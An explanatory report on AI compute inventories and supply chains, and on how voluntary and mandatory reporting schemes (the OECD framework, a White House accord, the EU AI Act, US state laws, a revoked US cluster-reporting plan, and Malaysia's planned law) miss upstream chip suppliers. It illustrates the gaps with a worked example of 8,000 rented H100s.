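# Voluntary reporting of AI compute and model sales, and the upstream suppliers it can miss

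## The AI supply chain and the records it leaves

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Governments, researchers and treaty designers want to know how much of it exists, who holds it, and who sells the models trained with it. Lists of this information, called inventories, rely mostly on what companies report about themselves, and companies tend to report what they own or sell but not who supplies them. Whether that omission matters depends on how chips reach their users and who records what along the way.

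Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so the research institute Epoch AI estimates them in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, from revenue, prices, analysts' figures and press coverage. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, so where the central estimate is a million chips, the true number could plausibly be 700,000 or 1.4 million. Nvidia, which has published totals for its Hopper and Blackwell generations, is the best documented company. Epoch has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which few analysts cover.

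### From toolmaker to model seller

The chain starts with the companies that build machines for chip factories. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography systems that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and it is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet type that the most advanced chips require. It sold 535 systems of all types in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. Foundries buy these machines and use them to make chips that other companies have designed. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest foundry. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, puts its market share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of capacity for the manufacturing processes labelled 5 nanometres and below, which leading AI chips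 use.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies dominate the supply. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (rounded) in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Shifts this large matter for outside estimates. Epoch estimates the size of the whole HBM market by dividing one maker's revenue by its market share, so an outdated share would make the total wrong. DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM derives, has a wider range of suppliers. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts China's CXMT at 9% of that market.

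A packager then joins the processor die and the memory stacks on a common base and tests the result. TSMC does much of this work itself using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), but demand has exceeded its capacity. US export rules call an independent packager an OSAT, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributes the growing AI orders of Taiwan's ASE, a leading OSAT, mainly to TSMC's shortfall. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed estimates that TSMC would reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and that OSATs would add 50,000 to 60,000, which would put between a quarter and a third of the capacity outside TSMC. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) described a plan to outsource more of the step that places chips on the wafer.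 TSMC had earlier outsourced mainly the later step, which mounts them on the substrate. As outsourcing grows, a count of AI chips from TSMC's own packaging lines would miss more of them.

Foundries, memory makers and packagers mostly fill orders from chip designers, which own the designs and usually have no factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest. It also estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced wafers. (A separate Epoch AI analysis, which dates the inputs differently, puts the wafer share at 12%.) Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre-family wafers than the four companies combined. Most HBM stacks and CoWoS packages end up in AI processors, but one can infer little about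 AI chips from a foundry's total output without separating out the orders for them.

Intermediaries operate between the chip designer and the user. Server makers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn and the American companies Dell and Supermicro, mount the chips on boards, commonly eight to a server. Distributors buy servers and resell them, sometimes to other resellers or to leasing firms. This part of the chain probably has the most companies, because a reseller needs a warehouse and some credit, far less than the tens of billions of dollars a foundry needs.

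The machines end up in a data center. Its owner may run them, or may be a colocation operator, which rents out space and power to companies with their own machines. A cloud provider rents out computing time to remote customers who never possess a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI analyst guesses that the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. This unit counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The last company in the chain is the model seller, which may be the developer itself, a cloud platform that resells access, or a company that has built its product from a base model, meaning an existing model that usually comes from someone else.

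### Upstream of whom

An upstream actor is anyone who supplies the reporting company, directly or through others, with chips, servers, computing time, data or models. Which actors are upstream depends on which company is reporting. For a model seller, they include the cloud provider and the developer of the base model. For a cloud provider, they start with the distributor or the server maker. For Nvidia, they include TSMC, the memory makers and the packagers. ASML, which supplies TSMC, has 5,100 suppliers of its own.

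Some companies operate at several points in the supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out computing time, and trains and sells models, but it gets its chips through its design partner Broadcom and the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI points out that because outside partners handle the manufacturing, finished chips that have not yet shipped do not appear on Google's balance sheet, while Nvidia's accounts do include its unsold inventory.

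*Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a supply chain in which companies around the world specialise in single production steps and components cross many borders before reaching a final consumer. A reporting scheme that covers suppliers has to stop at some point in this chain. For a count of AI chips, the foundry is probably the sensible point, because nothing further upstream is an AI chip yet.

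### Reports, and what it takes to trust them

A voluntary report is a statement that no law requires, and the company making it largely chooses what it covers. Examples include Nvidia's remarks about its shipments of Hopper and Blackwell chips, and many of the disclosures that companies make to the US government about their own possible export violations. GAO lists self-disclosure among the steps the private sector takes to comply with the chip rules.

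A mandatory self-report is one that the law requires but the company compiles itself. A listed company's accounts are a common example. TSMC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $40.20 billion, and the company regularly breaks down its wafer revenue by process generation. Epoch uses this breakdown to estimate wafer numbers. For the last quarter of 2025, it divided $10.08 billion of 5-nanometre revenue by its own estimate of $17,500 per wafer and got 576,000 wafers. The accounts don't give the number of AI chips, because financial reporting rules don't require it.

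A report is verified when someone else has checked it against evidence the reporter doesn't control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that companies or states declare the chips they have, and that inspectors then visit the data centers, count the chips and set up cameras so that none can be removed unseen.

Such a visit would test whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete, meaning that the declarer left nothing out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same problem in nuclear inspections. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons oblige states to declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure the material at the declared facilities. Those measurements cannot reveal a facility that a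 state has kept secret. To find one, inspectors depend on tips from intelligence agencies, their own limited information and visits to suspect sites. The older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably.

Inventories of AI compute can also be inaccurate about the chips they cover or leave chips out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, but warns that this figure excludes smuggled chips. The estimate may be correct for legal purchases and still understate the computing power in China.

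### One batch of 8,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents 8,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, from a cloud provider. The provider bought the chips through a distributor and keeps them in a colocation operator's data center. Every company in this chain keeps records for its own reasons, such as getting paid, clearing customs or tracing a defect.

| Holder | Record | What the batch looks like in it |
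|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer-lot record | About 200 wafers |
| Memory maker | Delivery note to the packager | About 660,000 gigabytes of HBM |
| Packager | Test results and packing list | 8,000 good chips, about 250 scrapped |
| Chip designer | Invoice | 8,000 chips and a price |
| Server maker | List of serial numbers | 1,000 servers |
| Distributor | Customs entry and resale invoice | 1,000 servers and a declared value |
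| Colocation operator | Lease | About 11 megawatts of power |
| Cloud provider | Asset register and rental contract | 17.3 million chip-hours over 90 days |
| Model developer | Training log | About 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Model seller | Customer accounts | Subscriptions and usage, no chips |

The number of wafers comes from a formula in Epoch AI's methodology, which divides the number of chips by the product of dies per wafer, the fraction of dies that work and the fraction of packages that survive assembly. With 60 dies per wafer, 70% of dies working and 97% of packages surviving, the batch takes 8,000 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.97), or 196 wafers. Epoch gives ranges of 50–85% for working dies and 95–99% for surviving packages, which put the total between about 160 and 280 wafers. The foundry and the packager know the actual yields, but an outsider has to guess them. The memory figure also allows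 for failed packages, since the 80 gigabytes of HBM in each one is lost. The landlord's 11 megawatts is the chips' maximum draw of 700 watts each, doubled for cooling and other overheads.

The companies' records also date the same chips differently. Epoch assumes that a foundry finishes the wafers about ten weeks before the finished chips are sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. On those assumptions, if Nvidia sells the batch on 1 April, TSMC finished the wafers around 21 January, and the chips fall into different quarters in the two companies' figures. Most of the records also identify only one or two adjacent companies in the supply chain. TSMC records Nvidia as its customer, and the developer has a contract with the cloud provider. Normally, no single document traces the chips from the wafer lot to the training run.

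The developer's entry is in FLOP, floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. An H100 can perform at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ of them per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40% of this peak. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives

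8,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

enough to cross some of the thresholds at which laws attach duties to a model.

Exporters use a different measure. Total processing performance (TPP), from the US export controls, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For one H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. The whole batch comes to about 127 million. A seller can calculate TPP from a data sheet before the chip leaves the factory, while FLOP depend on how long and how well somebody later uses it. Suppliers' reports can therefore set an upper limit on how much training a batch could do, but the actual amount is recorded only in the user's log.

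Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers keep such logs for every chip. In what they call compute accounting, a verifier confirms the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This check covers only registered chips. If the cloud provider reports its 8,000 H100s to a government inventory without naming TSMC, SK Hynix or the distributor, the total is still correct, because naming them would not add any chips. Adding TSMC's output to the provider's holdings would count the same chips twice.

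Suppose the distributor had imported 10,000 chips and sold the other 2,000 to a buyer who reports nothing. Inspectors could search the provider's hall and find exactly the 8,000 on its list, while the other 2,000 did as much training in 360 days as the declared 8,000 did in 90. The distributor's customs entries and Nvidia's invoices would include the missing chips, and any comparison of production with holdings, which nuclear material accountants call a material balance, has to start from figures like these. A total can be right even if a supplier isn't named, but nobody can test whether it is complete without that supplier's figures.

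## Whom present reporting schemes ask, and whom they leave out

Most AI reporting schemes start with the company that develops a model. Some require developers to report once their training compute crosses a threshold. No scheme described here that is still in force requires developers to name their chip suppliers. A 2023 US plan went one step up the supply chain, to the owners of large computing clusters, but the government dropped it before finishing the rules. US export rules do require some chip foundries and packagers to report, but for a different purpose, which is to keep chips from barred buyers.

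### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs what it calls the only international framework through which organisations report on their efforts to promote trustworthy AI. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 and which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Reporting began in February 2025, and the OECD launched a second version of its questionnaire on 28 May 2026.

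The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is voluntary and has no compute threshold. In its introduction to the scheme, the OECD invites developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI from across the value chain to report. At the end of November 2026, its public list held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. At least 15 organisations had filed in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school. No foundry or memory maker is among the named organisations, and neither is Nvidia.

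Some respondents also do business further up the supply chain. Amazon, which reported in 2025, designs chips and rents out computing time, and Fujitsu and NEC sell servers. But the form has no category for this work. Respondents can tick model developer, application developer or deployer, or write something else under "other".

The current questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions on matters from risk evaluation to the labelling of AI-generated content. None concerns the amount of training compute, the number of chips a company uses or where it got them. Respondents may give their size as a number of employees. A tick-box about restricting physical access to the machines that host a model mentions GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells. Another question covers research on environmental matters such as energy use and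 computational efficiency, but a company can answer it without giving its own consumption.

Suppliers appear in two lists of groups with which a company might share incident reports or work on reducing risks. Each list includes the line "Supply-chain partners (cloud, data providers etc.)", with room for names. In the security questions, a company can tick a box to show it has passed certain duties by contract to "model or infrastructure providers", but it does not have to identify them. A separate question covers sources of training data, as in the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Neither version has a question on compute quantities or chip suppliers.

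The developer in the earlier example, which rents 8,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 90 days, could answer all 31 questions truthfully and in detail without revealing that it had used 8,000 chips. Readers would learn the provider's name only if the developer shared incident reports or worked on risks with that provider and chose to name it. The answers would not mention the distributor or TSMC.

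The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, and does not review or verify the contents. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. Many companies would probably omit the quantities and prices in their supply contracts on those grounds, though an inventory of compute needs these figures.

### The White House accord

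On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out, they promised four layers of control over their models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do, during training and after release
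- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of the other three

All four concern the behaviour of models, and none deals with how much compute a company has or who supplied it. Nvidia's signature therefore adds less than one might hope, because the accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia took on the same duties as the other signatories and no extra duty to report its chip customers.

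The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company finds its own auditor, with no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reports. An auditor could in principle look at compute records while examining how a company monitors training, but the four layers don't require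 the auditor to do so or to pass the result to anyone outside the company.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second voluntary framework, which lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, Newsday reported. The government had not published the framework by 9 September, when a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as it stays confidential, outsiders cannot know whether officials ask developers to report their training compute or name their suppliers.

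### What developers publish about their models

Developers also publish their own documents with each major model, usually called system cards or model cards. These describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it found. They vary widely in how much they disclose about compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) withheld both the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) named Google's own TPU chips but gave no quantity. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) disclosed both the hardware and the compute, reporting 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the largest version.

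An outsider can roughly check a figure like Meta's. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, 30.84 million chip-hours would come to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close enough to Meta's stated 3.8 × 10²⁵ to make the claim believable. But both figures describe a single training run. Even if they were exact, an outsider could not work out from them how many chips Meta has in total or which companies it bought them through.

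Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT grade this kind of disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, in three groups: what goes into a model (including data, labour and compute), the model itself, and its distribution and use. The third edition, for 2025, covers 13 companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

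The average fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable. But companies already scored poorly on compute in the 2023 edition, earning 17% of the available points, compared with 63% for basic facts about the model. Compute was again among the low-scoring categories in 2025, along with data sources and downstream impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly report on AI.

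The Index comes closer to covering suppliers than the OECD's questionnaire does. Its first edition had separate indicators for the amount of compute, the type of hardware and the hardware's owner. A developer that rented its chips could earn the ownership point by naming the cloud provider. But the researchers award points for disclosure without testing whether it is true. They also grade only model developers, so a foundry or distributor that publishes nothing does not lower anyone's score.

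### Laws that start from training compute

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to report compute. It applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation of the computing resources, time and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Separate rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

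In the example, 8,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed do about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ on the 37th day. A developer that had planned a 90-day run would know this in advance, so its two weeks to notify the Commission would start well before that day. The Commission would get a reliable-looking number for the training run, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Act does not require the developer to name its cloud provider or the maker of the chips, so officials who wanted to check the number against the provider's rental records would first have to ask whose records to look at.

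The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that doesn't comply. If it learns of a model that a developer should have notified it about, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. But the Act doesn't provide a routine way for the Commission to learn of such a model. A regular report from cloud providers on their largest customers would be one.

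The two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All covered developers must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each new model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report incidents and makes large developers register with the state.

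Both laws use compute to decide who must report. Neither requires the developer to publish how much it used, so a reader of a Californian transparency report learns only that the figure exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The 8,000 H100s would need a full year to reach that threshold, so the example's 90-day run falls under neither law. The developer also calculates its own compute. If it undercounts, or splits the work in a way it thinks keeps it below the threshold, the state receives no report and has no supplier's figures to show that one is missing.

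Other recent legislation concentrates on developers' conduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans and incident reports, with safety audits in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. Such audits could make developers' statements more reliable, but they would be a poor way to find a developer or data center that had reported nothing, because an auditor works for a client who has already come forward.

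### The American plan to register clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required two groups of companies to report. Companies developing very capable models, including any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had to report on their training plans, security and test results. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had fast network connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The second requirement mattered more for an inventory because it covered companies that owned chips but didn't train models.

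In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed rules to put this into practice. Companies would report every quarter on their activities in that quarter and their plans for the following six months.

The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second was high. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, so the cloud provider in the example, with 8,000, would have had nothing to declare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, criticised the threshold in its comment on the proposal, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It calculated that a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days, and suggested that 10¹⁹ might be a better threshold, since training a model with that many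 operations would then take roughly a quarter of a year. Even with the lower threshold, it would have been unclear whether the provider had to report, because its 8,000 chips reach 0.8 × 10¹⁹ with 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, but twice that with 8-bit numbers.

The institute's larger proposal was a registry of all big aggregations of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual GPU. Several companies would have fed it:

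- chip-makers, with reports on large purchases and the identity of the buyers
- data centers, with the type and number of their chips
- developers, with the hardware they had used for each covered activity
- AI developers with their own clusters, with reports when they sold a significant number of chips

The institute called the result a "first cross-check" between developers, chip-makers and cloud operators. It wanted a second to follow, using checks built into the chips.

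Suppose all the companies in the example were American and the registry existed. Nvidia would report selling 10,000 H100s to the distributor, and the data center would report 8,000. BIS could then see that 2,000 chips had gone somewhere else, which no report from the developer could have shown. But the distributor would not have to report who bought them, because the duty to report resales would apply only to companies that develop advanced models. The institute also wanted "chip sellers" to keep track of where their chips were. If that term included distributors, the chips could be traced to the unknown buyer, but if it meant only companies like Nvidia, they could be traced only as far as the distributor unless the distributor cooperated.

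The proposal did not require foundries, packagers or memory makers to report. BIS would have had to trust Nvidia's sales figures or check them against data from other sources.

The government never tested any of this. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had made its rules final. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a further order soon afterwards that told officials to end all of the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced models. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the same month and also now defunct, would have made exporters file a certificate from buyers whose shipments under one of its licence exceptions totalled 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s (U.S. Department of Commerce). Klare sees the June 2026 order on vetting models as a more cautious turn in the administration's policy, but the vetting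 is voluntary.

### The case for asking politely

This history also supports voluntary schemes, which need no legislation and leave a new government less to repeal. More than ten months passed between Biden's order and the proposed rules, and the order was revoked four months later. The OECD opened its voluntary framework in February 2025 and had reports from 19 organisations by April, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

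Voluntary reporting can also cross borders. The OECD's list includes organisations from eleven countries, among them Japan, India and Romania, whereas a Californian official has little power over a company that does no business in California. But the list has gaps where they matter most for chips. No organisation has filed from Taiwan, China or the Netherlands, where TSMC, SMIC and ASML are based. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that eligibility depends partly on where an organisation is based, so some willing organisations may be unable to take part.

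Reporting probably takes companies little time or money. Much of the second questionnaire is tick-boxes, and the OECD designed it with small and medium-sized companies in mind. It also added an optional question about the staff time and money respondents spend, which may provide better evidence. Companies also seem to benefit from reporting. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, find that the first round of documentation had value for companies internally and externally, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that participants described internal benefits. But the participants volunteered, so companies that expected to gain nothing are not in the sample.

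One claimed advantage of voluntary reporting is candour. A company that fears a fine will have its lawyers write a report that answers only what the law requires. Without that fear, it might explain more. The Transparency Index offers some support for this. In 2023 its researchers searched public documents, but for the 2024 edition they asked developers to submit reports themselves, and developers released information that they had not published before. IBM's score of 95 points in 2025 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business.

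The argument for publishing reports is weaker for supply-chain data. The OECD publishes everything under the company's name, where competitors can read it, so a developer that named its cloud provider and the number of chips it rented would reveal the provider's business information as well as its own. A confidential report to a government would avoid this, but outsiders could not check it for errors, so someone inside the government would have to compare the reports.

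Voluntary schemes also depend on companies keeping their word. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the end of May 2026 to file under the OECD's new version. Six months later 35 reports had appeared, some from organisations that had made no pledge, and Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had pledged but not yet filed. The OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis, so these companies may just be late. But nobody can make them file, and a company with something to hide can stay away without penalty. Such gaps hardly matter in a survey of good practice, but they could leave a large part of the total out of a count of the world's AI chips.

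The table shows how each scheme treats each layer of the supply chain. "Counted" means the scheme produces a number of chips or an amount of compute. "May be named" means a reporter can mention the supplier but does not have to. A dash means the scheme does not require that layer to report and has no specific place for it.

| Scheme | Foundries, memory makers, packagers | Chip designers | Server makers, distributors | Cloud and data-center owners | Model developers |
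|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework (voluntary) | — | — | — | May be named | Report on risk practices, no compute figure |
| White House accord (voluntary) | — | Nvidia signed, no duty on chip sales | — | — | Promise controls and audits, no compute figure |
| System cards (mostly voluntary) | — | May be named | — | May be named | Counted if the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act (mandatory) | — | — | — | — | Counted above 10²⁵ FLOP |
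| SB 53 and RAISE Act (mandatory) | — | — | — | — | Report above 10²⁶ operations, no compute figure |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | — | — | — | Counted above 10²⁰ operations a second | Report above 10²⁶ operations |
| Future of Life Institute's registry (proposal) | — | Counted for large sales | Perhaps, as "chip sellers" | Counted | Report hardware used and chips resold |

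## How honest reports omit suppliers

An inventory can leave out a supplier, or its chips, without anyone lying. This can happen because nobody asked the right company, or because the company that answered didn't know. The remedy depends on the cause. A wider legal duty to report would cover a distributor that current rules miss, but it would do little when a landlord has never learned who uses the machines in the building.

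### Outside the duty, or under the threshold

The EU AI Act's reporting rules apply to companies that put models on the market, so TSMC and the distributor in the 8,000-chip example comply without reporting anything. Leaving them out makes a count wrong only if some of their buyers also don't report, like the one that bought the distributor's other 2,000 chips.

Thresholds leave out small holders on purpose, to spare them paperwork, but they can also leave out large ones. The revoked American plan measured computing power one data center at a time. Suppose a provider owns 200,000 H100s and keeps 50,000 in each of four cities. Together they can perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, twice the plan's threshold, but each site reaches only half of it, so the provider would not have had to report any of them. The provider may have split its chips because of power limits rather than to avoid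 the rule. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the whole fleet needs 280 megawatts, and few local grids can supply that much at one address. A rule that added up all of an owner's sites would cover this provider, but not four separate owners with 50,000 chips each.

The loss could be large. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which would leave about 5.8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents with other owners. Some of those owners, such as xAI, run clusters above the American threshold. It is unknown how much of the remaining compute is in smaller clusters.

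### A register of finished weapons

Governments have run a voluntary inventory of a different kind of hardware for more than thirty years. The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 to make the arms trade more transparent. Each year the UN asks its members to report, by 31 May, what they exported and imported in the previous calendar year. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists seven main categories:

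- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including rotary-wing armed drones
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Small arms and light weapons are an eighth category, which officials call the "plus one". It was added on a trial basis after an expert group recommended it in a report to the United Nations (2016). In the resolution included in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the General Assembly still asks for small-arms data only from states "in a position to do so".

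UNODA counts 175 states that have reported to the Register at least once, nearly the whole UN membership of 193, but far fewer report in any one year. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Secretariat, which collects reports under that separate treaty, also tracks the Register. In August 2026 it counted about 72 reports for 2025 and 76 for 2024. The ATT Secretariat (2025) had earlier counted 68 for 2024, so some states file late and the total for 2025 may still rise.

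About 37% of states reported to the Register for 2025, but UNODA estimates that it captures about 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. The UN also asks states with no transfers to send a "nil report". Without one, a reader can't tell whether a country traded nothing or didn't answer. Similarly, if a company is missing from a list of AI reports, a reader can't tell whether it had nothing to report or didn't respond.

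None of the eight categories is for components. If a state buys engines, guns and turrets abroad and assembles tanks at home, neither it nor its suppliers' governments have any tank transfers to report. The finished tanks appear in the Register only if the state adds optional background information on its holdings or its purchases from its own factories. The Arms Trade Treaty, which binds its members, does include obligations on parts and components, but these have evidently not been fully put into practice. *Activity Report 2025* (2026), by the campaign coalition Control Arms, describes the coalition's call for dedicated discussions on components, which the treaty's working groups took up in 2026.

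A similar register for AI servers would have the same gap. A country could import processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, package them at home, install the chips in its own servers and truthfully report that it had imported no AI servers. The register would then omit the chips and the names of the foundry and memory maker. For weapons, UNODA's 90% figure is somewhat reassuring because a few big exporters dominate the trade and report. But it is little help in estimating how many weapons a country can assemble from parts.

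### What a landlord doesn't know

Malaysia has become a large market for data centers, but its government is building an inventory of their chips almost from scratch. The country requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centers need not disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia. Officials therefore have a record of lawful exports but no matching record of imports.

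In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a disclosure law amid allegations that the cloud company Megaspeed had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centers would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they were bringing in. The minister then limited the plan to GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027.

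That limit makes sense for a government that mainly wants to satisfy Washington, but it produces a poor measure of compute. Chips too slow to fall under the American controls would go uncounted, however many a company connected. The word "GPU", read literally, would also exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. And the scope would change whenever Washington changed its list, so Malaysia's total could rise or fall even if nobody installed or removed a chip.

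Even for the chips it covers, the law may require information from people who don't have it. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity". In the 8,000-chip example, the landlord's lease records only 11 megawatts, and even the cloud provider doesn't know who the developer's customers are. If an official asks the landlord for the final user and the landlord honestly answers "unknown", the inventory can still contain the right number of chips, as long as someone asks the cloud provider to count them.

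The landlord's electricity bill is a weak substitute for that count. Eleven megawatts could run 8,000 H100s or about 5,500 of Nvidia's later B200s, and those B200s would be as fast as some 12,500 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays a similar judgement from Tom's Hardware that it is virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. The minister had not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

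He said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. If a data center declares its chips only once, when they arrive, the declaration may be true that day, but the inventory will still include the chips after they leave. To keep the inventory accurate, the law would need to require regular updates or link the inventory to export permits, though permits would not cover chips that left without one.

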